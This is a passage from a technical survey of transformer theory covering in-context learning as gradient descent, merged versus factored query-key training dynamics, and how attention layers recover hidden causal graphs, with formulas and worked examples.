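The best-known version of the claim that transformers run gradient descent concerns pretrained language models, where "gradient descent" often has a different meaning than in the regression work. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), it means fine-tuning the model's own parameters on the examples that would otherwise appear in the prompt. In the regression work, it means fitting a small linear model inside a forward pass. A matching interaction matrix in a regression model is evidence only about this second kind of gradient descent.

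Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) examined the similarity scores that earlier work had used to compare in-context learning with fine-tuning in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*. Untrained models scored about as well as trained ones, although they can't learn in context, so the scores were poor evidence that models learn in context by gradient descent. They also pointed out that a layer in a forward pass can use only the results of earlier layers, whereas the gradient for an early layer depends on later ones. A modified gradient procedure that respects the forward order raised the scores significantly.

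### Tests that would separate the algorithms

Prompts unlike those in training can distinguish many of the algorithms above, and the formulas give exact predictions:

| Change to the prompt | One linear step from zero | An algorithm that differs |
|---|---|---|
| Double the inputs, with labels to match | Four times too large | Least squares stays correct |
| Double the labels only | Prediction doubles | Noise-adaptive rescaling breaks the proportion |
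| Reverse the sign of every label | Prediction reverses | A step from a nonzero start doesn't simply reverse |
| Add one vector to every example's input, leaving labels unchanged | Prediction generally changes | Softmax heads that copy only labels give the same output |

The last row holds because the added vector changes all of the query's scores by the same amount. Vladymyrov and colleagues' results show how useful such shifts can be. When they trained models on only two noise levels, the full model had a lower error than the diagonal model on those levels but did worse on others.

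Testing the intermediate steps requires changing the residual stream partway through the model. An experimenter could overwrite the label coordinates after the first layer with $\delta^\top x_i$ for a chosen vector $\delta$, leaving the inputs and the query's running prediction unchanged. If those coordinates normally hold the unexplained part of each label, the remaining layers should add exactly $x_q^\top (I - R)\,\delta$ to the prediction, where $R$ is the product of the factors $I - A_\ell S$ for those layers. A model that only happens to have the right output need not pass this test. Vladymyrov and colleagues' layer-by-layer losses are weaker evidence because they come from recording the intermediate predictions without altering them.

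### The case for the gradient reading

Defenders of the gradient-descent reading can reply that its rivals mostly redescribe the same formula, while the gradient version has led to correct predictions. It explained why a layer trained on one range of inputs fails on a wider range, and suggested that extra layers would act as extra steps. It also simplifies the theory. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* studies the best gradient-descent process in place of the transformer's weights, on the grounds that the two give equivalent outputs. Vladarean and colleagues concede that the approach doesn't account for how in-context learning emerges in real language models, but value its exact results about what a small unit of attention can compute.

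The reply is convincing for linear attention with the zero blocks in place. There the equality holds at every layer and for every input, and a layer is still a gradient step even though it is also a smoother. The reply is less convincing for the models trained on varying noise, whose effective step sizes depend on the labels in the prompt. Vladymyrov and colleagues present the algorithm in those models as new.

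## Training one merged matrix or two separate factors

Much of the theory in the last two sections assumes that $M$ is trained as one free matrix, whereas real transformers train $W_Q$ and $W_K$ separately. Theorists merge the two because it simplifies the loss. If they also hold the value-output path fixed, the prediction of a linear-attention layer is linear in the entries of $M$, so the squared error is quadratic in those entries and the training path can be solved exactly. With two separate factors, the squared error is a polynomial of degree four in their entries.

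Recent work on harder models still uses merged matrices. In *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*, Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett (2026) prove convergence for softmax networks of any depth with all layers training at once, whereas earlier multilayer analyses trained one layer at a time. They use one merged matrix per layer, and their guarantee covers a purpose-built optimiser, not ordinary gradient descent.

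The merged and separate forms can express the same functions if the head dimension is large enough or if enough heads add their outputs together. Training can still follow very different paths in the two forms, and it sometimes reaches different solutions.

### How factoring changes a gradient step

Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $M$. Training $M$ directly moves it along $-G$. Training the factors moves $W_Q$ along $-W_K G^\top$ and $W_K$ along $-W_Q G$, so for small steps their product moves as

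$$\frac{dM}{dt} = -\big(W_Q^\top W_Q\, G + G\, W_K^\top W_K\big).$$

The factors thus rescale the gradient by their current size. Multiplying $W_Q$ by 10 and dividing $W_K$ by 10 leaves $M$ unchanged, but it multiplies the first term by 100 and divides the second by 100, so the same $M$ moves in a different direction.

Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, show that this dependence on the factors disappears if they start out balanced, meaning that $W_Q W_Q^\top = W_K W_K^\top$. The factors then stay balanced, and the two rescaling matrices become $(MM^\top)^{1/2}$ and $(M^\top M)^{1/2}$, so the path depends on $M$ alone. This path is a preconditioned descent whose preconditioner grows in proportion to $M$, much as if the learning rate rose during training.

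Suppose $M = \mathrm{diag}(0.5, 0.01)$ and the gradient is minus the identity, so increasing either diagonal entry reduces the loss equally fast. Training $M$ directly raises both entries at a rate of 1, while training balanced factors raises the first at a rate of 1 and the second at 0.02. Factored training therefore grows $M$ fastest in the directions where it is already large, and it barely changes a matrix near zero.

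### The merged model: one plateau and one drop

What this does to in-context learning is the subject of Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*. They trained one layer of linear attention with several heads on the noise-free regression task of the earlier sections. Write $\beta = \frac1n \sum y_i x_i$ for the correlation in the prompt, $A_h$ for the input block of head $h$, and $v_h$ for the number by which that head multiplies labels. The merged model predicts

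$$\hat y = \sum_h v_h\, x_q^\top A_h\, \beta = \sum_h v_h\, \langle A_h,\ x_q \beta^\top \rangle ,$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies matching entries of two matrices and adds the results.

The $d^2$ entries of $x_q\beta^\top$ depend only on the prompt. Each is cubic because it multiplies a coordinate of the query by a coordinate of an example and a label. The attention layer is therefore a two-layer linear network with these $d^2$ features as inputs and one hidden unit per head. The two models give the same output for every prompt, so they train identically under any optimiser. In a run with $d = 4$, $n = 31$ and eight heads, their loss curves matched.

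The equivalence makes the fixed points easy to find. Let $\Delta$ be the average of $(y_q - \hat y)\, x_q\beta^\top$, which measures how much of the answer the features could still explain. With a time constant $\tau$, gradient flow gives

$$\tau \dot v_h = \langle A_h, \Delta\rangle, \qquad \tau \dot A_h = v_h\, \Delta .$$

Training has fixed points only where $\Delta = 0$, which is the global minimum, or where every $v_h$ is zero, in which case the model predicts zero. The second kind is unstable. A model with small initial weights stays near it for about $\tau \ln(1/w_0) / \lVert\Sigma^2\rVert_F$, where $w_0$ is the initial size of the weights, and then the loss falls in one abrupt drop.

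When all inputs have unit variance and $w_0$ is very small, the whole path has a formula. The prediction is $\sigma(t)\, x_q^\top\beta$, with

$$\sigma(t) = \frac{e^{2\sqrt d\, t/\tau}}{\big(1 + \frac{d+1}{n}\big)\big(e^{2\sqrt d\, t/\tau} - 1\big) + \sqrt d / w_0^2} .$$

This is an S-shaped curve. For $d = 4$, $n = 31$ and $w_0 = 0.01$, it reaches 10% of its final value at $1.9\tau$ and 90% at $3.0\tau$. Starting with weights ten times smaller delays the drop by only $1.15\tau$ and doesn't change its steepness.

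With unequal variances, the shape of $A_h$ changes as well as its size. At the start $\Delta$ equals $\Sigma^2$, so every $A_h$ aligns with $\Sigma^2$ during the plateau. If the variances are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the plateau entry for the first direction is 16 times the entry for the last. At the end of training, with 31 examples per prompt, these two entries are 2.25 and 7.38, so the matrix just before the drop has them in the opposite order from the preconditioner it later becomes.

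The heads also end up redundant, and all eight in the experiment learned the same thing. This happens because the difference $v_h v_g - \langle A_h, A_g\rangle$ stays constant during training for every pair of heads, which forces all the $A_h$ to be multiples of one matrix when the initialization is small.

### Separate factors: one eigenvector at a time

In the separate model with a head dimension of 1, $A_h = q_h k_h^\top$ for two vectors $q_h$ and $k_h$, and the prediction is

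$$\hat y = \sum_h v_h\, (q_h^\top x_q)(k_h^\top \beta) .$$

With at least $d$ heads, this model can express everything the merged one can. However, each term multiplies three trained quantities, so the layer is equivalent to a sum of three-layer linear networks, which have many more fixed points.

Suppose that some heads have fitted exactly a given subset of the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ and that all other heads are zero. The gradient on $A_h$ then contains only the remaining eigenvectors, each with strength $\lambda_i^2$. The trained heads don't change, because their $q_h$ and $k_h$ are perpendicular to those eigenvectors. The zero heads don't change either, because each of their gradients contains a factor of zero. Every subset therefore gives a fixed point, so there are $2^d$ in all, or 16 when $d = 4$.

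From small initial weights, training passes close to only $d + 1$ of them, in a definite order. In a head that hasn't yet grown, the part of $q_h$ and $k_h$ along eigenvector $i$ grows at a rate proportional to $\lambda_i^2$. For the variances above, these rates are in the ratio 16:9:4:1. The part along the first eigenvector gets further ahead over time, so by the time the head is large enough to affect the loss, it points almost entirely along that eigenvector. Once the head has fitted that direction, it disappears from the gradient, and the part along the second eigenvector grows fastest in the remaining heads.

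Zhang, Singh and colleagues trained four such heads on these variances with 31 examples per prompt. In each of six runs, the loss fell in four drops, with plateaus at the levels that their theory predicts:

| Eigenvectors learned | Loss with 31 examples | Loss with very long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0 |

During each drop, one head does nearly all the changing. Its query and key vectors are both close to $v e_i$, where $e_i$ is the new eigenvector, and its size follows

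$$\tau \dot v = \lambda_i^2 v^2 - \lambda_i^3\Big(1 + \frac{1 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/\lambda_i}{n}\Big) v^5 .$$

While $v$ is small, the first term dominates, and the plateau lasts for about $\tau/(\lambda_i^2 v_0)$, where $v_0$ is the size of the head when the plateau begins. Halving $v_0$ doubles this time, whereas in the merged model it adds a fixed amount. Later plateaus tend to last longer because their eigenvalues are smaller. Their timing also varies more between runs because it depends on the random initial weights and all the training up to that point.

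The growth stops when $v^3$ equals the entry of the optimal preconditioner for that direction, so both kinds of training end with the same sum of $v_h A_h$ over heads. With a merged matrix, each head holds a scaled copy of the whole preconditioner, while with separate factors, each head holds one eigenvector of it.

### Stopping between drops

A separate model that stops training on a plateau has learned a recognisable method. After $m$ drops, and with long prompts, its prediction is

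$$\hat y = \sum_{i=1}^m (w^\top e_i)(e_i^\top x_q) .$$

This is principal component regression, which fits a linear model using only the $m$ directions in which the inputs vary most. With all $d$ directions it becomes least squares, within the limits of a fixed preconditioner described earlier.

For example, if $w = (2, -1, 3, 1)$ and $x_q = (1, 1, 1, 1)$ in the coordinates given by the four eigenvectors, the right answer is 5. The model predicts 2 after the first drop, and 1, 4 and 5 after the next three. The second component makes this prediction worse, although it lowers the average error over prompts.

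Principal component regression usually computes its components from the data it is given, but the attention layer uses components stored in its weights, which come from the covariance of the training inputs. A model that has learned only the first two components will therefore not use the fourth, even if the inputs in a new prompt vary mainly along that direction.

### Head dimension, initial scale and softmax

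Training has fewer plateaus when heads are larger. A head of dimension $R$ has $R$ pairs of query and key vectors but only one $v_h$, which appears in the gradient of every pair. As the first pair grows, $v_h$ grows too, and the larger $v_h$ speeds up the growth of the other pairs in the same head. A long plateau occurs only when a new head has to start from near zero.

With eight input directions and nine heads, the loss had clear plateaus after $0, 1, 2, \dots, 7$ learned directions for $R = 1$, after 0, 2, 4 and 6 for $R = 2$, and after 0 and 4 for $R = 4$. By the same rule, $R = 8$ leaves only the initial plateau, as in the merged model. The difference between the two parametrisations therefore depends on head size relative to the number of directions to learn. Loss curves for 32 and 64 input coordinates looked similar, though noisier.

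The number of drops in the loss doesn't necessarily equal the number of distinct eigenvalues. With eigenvalues of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, rank-one heads could still learn directions with equal eigenvalues at different times, because the heads started with different random weights. In some runs, the loss didn't plateau between those times.

Larger initial weights shorten the plateaus in both models, and at the largest scales tested the loss decayed from the start. Zhang, Singh and colleagues note that practical initialisations often lie between the small and large extremes, so the sharp staircase is a limiting case. The theory also requires the tasks to average to zero. When some training prompts shared one fixed $w$, the merged model memorised it as well as learning in context, and the weight blocks that the analysis sets to zero did not stay at zero.

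The same pattern appeared in simulations with softmax attention. Merged training gave one drop in the loss, while separate training of rank-one heads gave several, with slow phases between them. The simulations covered only one small task and have no matching derivation, but they make it unlikely that the staircase is an artefact of removing the softmax.

### Different attention at the same loss

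In linear attention, a head with $M = 0$ outputs zero, so its value-output path can't learn until $M$ is nonzero. A softmax head with $M = 0$ instead averages its context evenly, so its value-output path can start learning immediately. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) describes this kind of training, in which the query and key matrices stay small while the other weights grow. The query and key matrices become active only later, and then collapse towards low rank. How sharp attention becomes can then depend on whether the query-key or value-output weights learn faster.

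Vashisht and Ramaswamy tested this on next-token prediction with four classes of sequence. Each class had ten informative tokens of its own, and all classes shared ten common ones. They trained four versions of a one-layer softmax model, one for each combination of merged or factored query-key and value-output matrices. All four learned to predict the right token with high confidence. The two versions with a merged value-output matrix put most of their attention on informative tokens, but the fully factored version made many correct predictions with little attention on them.

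To find out why, they held attention fixed and trained only the value-output path. The factored path reached almost zero loss with 20% of attention on informative tokens, so sharpening attention beyond about 40% could reduce the loss very little. The merged path learned more slowly, so sharper attention kept reducing the loss for longer. In this experiment, merging or factoring the value-output matrices strongly affected the attention pattern, even though those matrices aren't used to compute the attention scores.

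For the fully merged version, they derived how fast the two parts grow, assuming orthogonal tokens and zero initial weights. Let $r$ be the learning rate for $M$ divided by the learning rate for the value-output matrix. As long as attention on informative tokens stays below some level short of 100%, the sizes grow as

$$\mu_{OV} \sim \log(1+t), \qquad \mu_{QK} \sim r\,\log^2(1+t),$$

up to constant factors. The square arises because the gradient for $M$ is proportional to what the value-output matrix has already learned. With $K$ classes, $b$ informative tokens per class and a fraction $\alpha$ of attention on informative tokens, dividing one growth equation by the other gives

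$$\frac{d\mu_{QK}}{d\mu_{OV}} = r\,\frac{K-1}{K b}\,(1-\alpha)\,\mu_{OV} .$$

One of their simulated settings had five classes with 50 informative tokens each, and prompts with five informative and 50 background tokens. Uniform attention would put 9% of its weight on the informative tokens. When we solve the equations until the model gives the right answer a probability of 99.9%, that share is 12% for $r = 0.01$, 44% for $r = 1$ and 98% for $r = 100$. The size of $M$ at the end of training thus depends as much on the learning rates as on the task.

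They then raised only the query-key learning rate in models trained on real text. The last column gives the share of examples in which much of the attention fell on tokens that human annotators or grammatical rules mark as relevant.

| Task | Query-key rate multiplied by | Test score | Examples with concentrated attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (question answering) | 20 | 56.1 to 56.9 | 12.7% to 43.0% |
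| Subject-verb agreement | 100 | 92.4 to 93.4 | 41.7% to 76.9% |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 30 | 55.7 to 56.9 | 0% to 43.5% |

This is good evidence that relative learning speed shapes attention, but only indirect evidence about factoring, because the experiment changed the learning rate and kept the parametrisation the same. Vashisht and Ramaswamy also caution that sharper attention does not necessarily explain what a model does faithfully.

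### How the number of training tasks determines the merged matrix

The regression results above assume unlimited prompts. Two statistical physics papers study training on a finite number $P$ of prompts, each with its own $w$, so $P$ is both the dataset size and the number of tasks. The first, *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (Li, Bai and Huang, 2025), merges the query and key matrices and fixes the value matrix at the identity. The prediction becomes $\hat y = \sum_i s_i \sigma_i$, where the $\sigma_i$ are the entries of $M$ and the prompt determines the $s_i$.

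Squaring the error produces products $s_i s_j \sigma_i \sigma_j$, which have the same form as the energy of a spin glass, a disordered magnet whose parts interact. The paper defines the interaction $J_{ij}$ as minus the average of $s_i s_j$ over prompts. This "interaction matrix" couples pairs of weights, whereas $M$ couples pairs of positions. For ten input coordinates, $M$ is 11 by 11 and $J$ is 121 by 121. $J$ depends only on the training data and helps define the problem that $M$ solves.

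With equal input variances and long prompts, the best input block of $M$ is the identity in the scaling used by Li and colleagues. Training on 1,000 prompts of 100 examples each produced a clear diagonal, but training on ten prompts did not. When the number of training prompts $P$ is smaller than $d^2$, *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* counts $d^2 - P$ directions in which the loss is exactly flat if the label block is zero and there is no penalty on large weights. For $d = 10$ and $P = 60$, that is 40 of the 100 directions. Li and colleagues show in their supplement that the loss is convex, so the landscape at small $P$ is better described as having a connected flat region. They describe it as having many local minima that trap training.

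In the solvable model with $d = 10$ and a small weight penalty, the training loss fell with both 10 and 100 prompts. The test loss rose with 10 prompts, as the model memorised them, and fell with 100.

Fixing the value matrix also removes the plateau. Because the prediction is linear in $M$, the gradient at $M = 0$ isn't zero, and each direction approaches its final value exponentially. If the inputs have unequal variances and prompts are long, the rate for a direction with variance $\lambda$ is proportional to $\lambda^3$, so a direction with variance 0.4 is learned 64 times as fast as one with variance 0.1. Learning high-variance directions first is therefore not evidence of separate factors, though learning them in steps can be.

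| What training changes | Trained quantities in each product | Loss from a small start |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ only | 1 | Falls immediately |
| $M$ and the value-output path | 2 | One plateau, then a drop |
| Rank-one queries and keys, and the value-output path | 3 | Up to $d$ plateaus and drops |

Li and colleagues compared merged and separate training for $d = 20$. At $P/d^2 = 1.8$, or 720 prompts, both gave nearly the same test error and similar diagonal matrices, and the separate version converged slightly faster on test tasks. At $P/d^2 = 0.3$, or 120 prompts, neither learned the diagonal matrix, but the separate version ended with a lower test error. Neither version produced a staircase, which is compatible with the results on rank-one heads because the factors in this experiment were full-sized, the variances were equal and the value matrix was fixed.

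### End points and paths

Li and colleagues justify using the merged matrix by the agreement at large $P$. That seems right for the final predictions. When the data determine the function, both parametrisations learn the same one, and it is easier to find by analysing the merged matrix. This analysis also extends easily to more realistic training. If the models have to predict every token in a sequence, so that the number of examples $n$ ranges from 1 to 31, the end points of both models depend on prompt length only through the average of $1/n$, which is 0.13. The preconditioner therefore shrinks as if every prompt had 7.7 examples.

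When the data leave part of $M$ undetermined, merged and separate training can arrive at different matrices. Sheen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention*, prove this for a classification task with separable data. When separate training reaches the minimal loss, it also minimises the nuclear norm of $M$, the sum of its singular values. Earlier work had found that merged training favours a small Frobenius norm.

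A small matrix shows how the two preferences differ. Suppose the data require three entries to be 1 and say nothing about the fourth:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & ? \end{pmatrix}.$$

Minimizing the Frobenius norm sets the missing entry to 0, while minimizing the nuclear norm sets it to 1, which gives a matrix of rank 1. If the rows and columns stand for tokens, the second token's score with itself is 0 in one model and 1 in the other, although both fit the data. However, a preference for low rank doesn't obviously explain the lower test error at $P/d^2 = 0.3$, because the correct matrix in that experiment was the identity, which has full rank.

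A merged analysis can be wrong about the individual heads even when the final predictions agree, because it predicts identical heads, whereas separate rank-one heads specialise. It can also miss most of what happens before training ends. If training with separate factors stops after two drops in the loss, the model performs regression on two principal components, and none of the merged model's fixed points corresponds to that algorithm.

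## Recovering a hidden causal graph from the position block

The regression models in the last three sections stored properties of the training data, such as the covariance of the inputs, in the input block of $M$. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, designed a task in which the model has to store links between positions instead. The experimenter chooses these links before training. The position-position block of the first layer has a row and a column for every position, so after training we can compare it with the chosen links entry by entry.

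### A fixed graph with changing probabilities

Each of the $T$ positions in a sequence holds one of $S$ tokens. A directed graph, the same for every sequence, gives each position at most one parent, which always comes earlier. Positions without a parent are roots. For each sequence, the experimenter draws a new transition matrix $\pi$, where $\pi(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that a position holds $s'$ if its parent holds $s$. Root tokens are drawn from the stationary distribution $\mu$, which gives the long-run frequency of each token under $\pi$. The last token, $s_T$, is instead drawn uniformly from the $S$ tokens. The model must predict the next token, which is drawn from $\pi(\cdot \mid s_T)$.

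The graph never changes, so the weights can store it, but the model has to estimate $\pi$ separately for each sequence. If every position's parent is the position before it, the sequence is a Markov chain and an induction head solves the task. If the parent of each even position is the odd position before it, the sequence consists of input-output pairs, much like a regression prompt with tokens instead of vectors.

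### Appending outputs instead of adding them

In an ordinary residual stream, tokens, positions and earlier outputs can overlap. Nichani and colleagues used a disentangled transformer, which appends each head's output to the stream instead of adding it. The stream at each position starts as a one-hot vector (a single 1 and zeros elsewhere) for the token, followed by another for the position. Each head then appends a weighted average of the vectors it attends to. With ten tokens, 20 positions and one head per layer, the stream has 30 coordinates at first, 60 after one layer and 120 after two. Each head has one merged matrix in place of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and the final output matrix replaces the value-output paths.

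Nichani and colleagues proved that every attention-only transformer has a disentangled equivalent with the same number of layers and heads. In the first layer, the equivalent's matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} E & P \end{pmatrix}^\top M \begin{pmatrix} E & P \end{pmatrix},$$

where $E$ and $P$ hold the token and position embeddings. This is the effective interaction matrix, and its quadrants are the token and position blocks described earlier. In the second layer, one block compares a position's own token with a token that the first layer stored elsewhere. That block equals $E^\top M C E$, the matching matrix of an induction head. Training a disentangled transformer therefore means training effective matrices directly.

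The converse also holds, although the ordinary transformer may need as many coordinates as the final disentangled stream, which is 120 here. Both results are only about which functions the two architectures can compute, so gradient descent may still take different paths in them, as it does for merged and separate query and key matrices.

### The trained matrices

For the main experiment, Nichani and colleagues drew each row of $\pi$ from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.1, which tends to put most of the probability on a few tokens. They trained a two-layer model for $2^{17}$ (131,072) steps on batches of 1,024 sequences. Every matrix started at zero and every entry was trainable, but only one block of each matrix became large.

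| Matrix | Size | Block that grew | What it became |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 30 × 30 | Position to position (20 × 20) | The graph's adjacency matrix |
| Layer 2 | 60 × 60 | Own token to stored token (10 × 10) | The identity |
| Output | 10 × 120 | Token retrieved by layer 2 (10 × 10) | The identity |

An adjacency matrix has a 1 in row $i$, column $j$ if position $j$ is the parent of position $i$, and 0s elsewhere. For a Markov chain, the 1s form a line just below the diagonal. The same three blocks grew for the chain, the input-output pairs and a random graph.

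To measure the match, Nichani and colleagues generated 20 random graphs with 20 positions and three tokens, in which each position was a root with probability one half. On average, the non-root positions put 0.837 of their first-layer attention on their true parent, with a standard deviation of 0.054 across graphs. Uniform attention would have given about 0.14.

### A forward pass

Suppose that position 1 is the parent of positions 2 and 3, position 2 is the parent of 4, and position 3 is the parent of 5. Positions 1 and 6 are roots. On the sequence C A A B C A, a model with the trained pattern, and a scale of 10 in the second layer, computes the following:

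| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | C | A | A | B | C | A |
| Parent | none | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | none |
| Stored by layer 1 | C | C | C | A | A | average of all six |
| Score from position 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Attention from position 6 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.003 |

In the first layer, each position attends to its parent and stores the parent's token. A root's row in the position block is zero, so a root attends evenly to every visible position. Position 6 is a root, so it stores an average that is half A, which gives it half the full score. In the second layer, position 6, which holds an A, attends to the positions whose stored token is A. Those positions hold B and C, so the model gives B and C a probability of about one half each. A previous-token induction head would attend to positions 3 and 4 and predict A or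 B.

As the scales grow, the prediction approaches the observed frequency of each token among the children of $s_T$:

$$\hat\pi(s' \mid s_T) = \frac{\#\{i : s_{p(i)} = s_T \text{ and } s_i = s'\}}{\#\{i : s_{p(i)} = s_T\}},$$

where $p(i)$ is the parent of $i$ and $\#$ counts the members of a set.

### Why the parent's entry grows fastest

The model isn't given the graph, and its loss depends only on the last prediction. To explain how training still finds the parents, Nichani and colleagues analysed a reduced model in which the other blocks stay at zero and the output block is already the identity. The matching block starts at $\beta_0 I$ with a very small $\beta_0$, so the second layer initially attends almost evenly to the whole sequence.

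Let $a_{ij}$ be the first-layer attention from position $i$ to position $j$. Increasing $a_{ij}$ stores more of $s_j$ at position $i$. If $s_j$ happens to equal the last token, position $i$ then gets slightly more attention in the second layer and $s_i$ gets a slightly higher predicted probability. This lowers the loss on average if $s_i$ is a likely successor of $s_j$, compared with how common $s_i$ is in general. The benefit is

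$$g_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi(s_i \mid s_j)}{\mu(s_i)}\right] - 1 ,$$

where the average is over transition matrices and sequences. For long sequences, gradient descent changes entry $(i,j)$ of the position block by approximately

$$\frac{\beta_0}{ST}\, a_{ij}\Big(g_{ij} - \sum_k a_{ik}\, g_{ik}\Big)$$

times the learning rate. An entry therefore grows if its benefit is above the average for its row, weighted by current attention.

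If $j$ is the parent of $i$, $g_{ij}$ is exactly the $\chi^2$ mutual information between the two tokens for a given $\pi$, averaged over the draws of $\pi$. This measures how far the tokens are from being independent:

$$I_{\chi^2}(s_i; s_j) = \sum_{s, s'} P(s)\,P(s') \left(\frac{P(s, s')}{P(s)\,P(s')} - 1\right)^2 .$$

For any earlier position $j$ other than the parent of $i$, $g_{ij}$ is at most the mean of two mutual informations, one between $s_i$ and its parent and one between $s_i$ and $s_j$. Any dependence between $s_j$ and $s_i$ has to pass through the parent of $i$, so by the data processing inequality the second is no larger than the first. Under the paper's assumptions it is strictly smaller, so the parent has the largest benefit in the row. Its entry grows fastest, and continues to do so as attention concentrates on it. A root is independent of all earlier positions, so every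 $g_{ij}$ for an earlier $j$ is zero and the row hardly changes.

When the order of the variables is known, the Chow-Liu algorithm, a standard method from 1968 for fitting trees to data, would also find the parents by choosing the earlier position with the highest mutual information. Gradient descent finds the same graph because its update contains this mutual information.

### A binary chain

The benefits are easy to calculate for a chain of three positions with two tokens. Suppose that each position holds a different token from its parent with probability $q$, and let $\lambda = 1 - 2q$. Two tokens $k$ steps apart are equal with probability $(1 + \lambda^k)/2$. The ratio inside $g_{ij}$ is $1 + \lambda$ if they are equal and $1 - \lambda$ if they differ, and averaging gives $g_{ij} = \lambda^{k+1}$. The benefits for position 3 are then:

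| Position attended to | $q$ always 0.1 | $q$ either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (grandparent) | 0.512 | 0 |
| 2 (parent) | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 (itself) | 0.8 | 0 |

The parent scores higher than the grandparent in both columns, as the data processing inequality requires. But in the first column, position 3 itself scores higher than the parent. This is consistent with the inequality, because no other token carries more information about $s_3$ than $s_3$ does. Starting from uniform attention, the first gradient step would raise position 3's entry for itself and slightly lower its entry for the parent.

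The paper avoids this with its constant-mean assumption, under which every transition has probability $1/S$ when averaged over the draws of $\pi$. A token is then no more likely than any other to follow itself, so the benefit of self-attention averages to zero. The second column meets this assumption. The grandparent's benefit also averages to zero there, since it is 0.512 in half the sequences and −0.512 in the other half. It is negative when $q = 0.9$ because two changes usually restore the original token, whereas $\pi$ favours a change. In a longer chain, the great-grandparent would have a benefit of 0.41 in either column, so the parent needn't be the only position with a positive benefit.

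### The theorem and new transition matrices

The main theorem covers the reduced model, trained in two stages. Gradient descent first changes only the position block, then only the matching block. Besides the constant mean, the theorem assumes that every transition probability is at least $\gamma/S$ for some $\gamma > 0$, that each token carries some information about its children, that relabelling the tokens doesn't change the distribution of $\pi$, and that at least a fraction $\gamma$ of positions have parents. After the first stage, each of these positions puts at least $1 - O(1/T)$ of its attention on its parent. After the second, the loss exceeds the lowest possible value by at most the order of

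$$\frac{\log T}{T_{\text{eff}}^{\,c\gamma}},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant.

The effective length $T_{\text{eff}}$ is $T$ divided by the largest number of leaves (positions without children) in any one tree of the graph. For a chain or a set of pairs, it equals $T$. If one position were the parent of nearly all the others, it would be about 1, because the sequence would contain examples of what follows only a single token, and the theorem would give no useful guarantee. Since $\gamma$ can be small, the bound on the error may fall very slowly with length even for a chain.

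The trained model also works for transition matrices unlike those in training. If a new matrix has no transition probability below $\gamma/S$, then with probability at least 0.99 the model predicts the true probabilities with the same order of error. Its weights encode the graph but no particular $\pi$, whereas the linear-attention layer in the regression experiments was tied to the training covariance. If the graph's links changed, the first layer would still attend to the old parents.

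### Several parents

If each token depends on $k$ earlier tokens, called its parents, one head can't store them separately because it appends only one weighted average. Nichani and colleagues constructed a model with $k$ heads in the first layer, each copying one parent. At the last position, first-layer heads copy the next token's parents, and the second layer attends to positions whose stored parents all match them. The second layer's queries and keys therefore both come from first-layer heads.

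Training produced this arrangement in three cases. In the first, each token depended on the previous two, in the second on the previous three, and in the third on the previous token and one about halfway back to the start. Each head learned a single set of parents. The heads had to start with small random weights, because identical heads would have received identical gradients. Nichani and colleagues left a proof for tokens with multiple parents to future work.

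In *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the position blocks of several heads to maximise attention weighted by mutual information. When every head used the same weighting, they all settled on the same parent. They fixed this by giving head $\ell$ its own weighting, based on the transition probabilities from parent $\ell$ alone. In the $\chi^2$ version, the weighting has the same form as $g_{ij}$, with those single-parent probabilities in place of $\pi$. They proved that a version based on the more common Kullback-Leibler divergence leads each head to its own parent, and in experiments on a graph with ten positions both versions recovered all the links. However, the model has only one attention layer and doesn't predict tokens. The objective also assigns a parent to each head in advance, which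 training on next-token prediction doesn't do.

*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025), which also uses a $T \times T$ position matrix for each first-layer head, suggests why ordinary training can be slow to find all the parents. It shows that predictors based on fewer of the preceding tokens are near-stationary points, where the gradient almost vanishes, so training can linger at a solution that uses only some of the parents. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (2024) analyses training for the same kind of data with a feed-forward network and normalisation included. A modified $\chi^2$ criterion selects the parents by balancing the information they provide against the complexity of the model. Cheng and colleagues point out that the feed-forward network represents the graph in this model, so the attention matrices alone would not reveal it.

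Even with the right parents, the model may give weight to partial matches as well as exact ones. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens when the second layer's weights are finite. Suppose the next token depends on the previous two and each matching token adds 2 to the score. A position that matches both gets a weight of $e^4 \approx 55$, and one that matches only one gets $e^2 \approx 7.4$, so ten partial matches outweigh a single exact match. This can improve predictions when exact matches are rare and contexts with a token in common have similar successors. Adding a start token to the sequence also lets the model add a constant to every count, so tokens it hasn't seen get some probability. Nichani and colleagues had to add a small constant to the predicted probabilities by hand to keep the loss finite.

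### Training every part at once

The proof by Nichani and colleagues fixes most entries at zero and trains the two remaining blocks in turn. Their experiments worked without either restriction, so the proof explains why the graph is a good solution but not how joint training finds it. In the proof, the position block can learn first only because the set-up already has the output block in place and a nonzero matching block. With $\beta_0 = 0$, the first-layer gradient would vanish.

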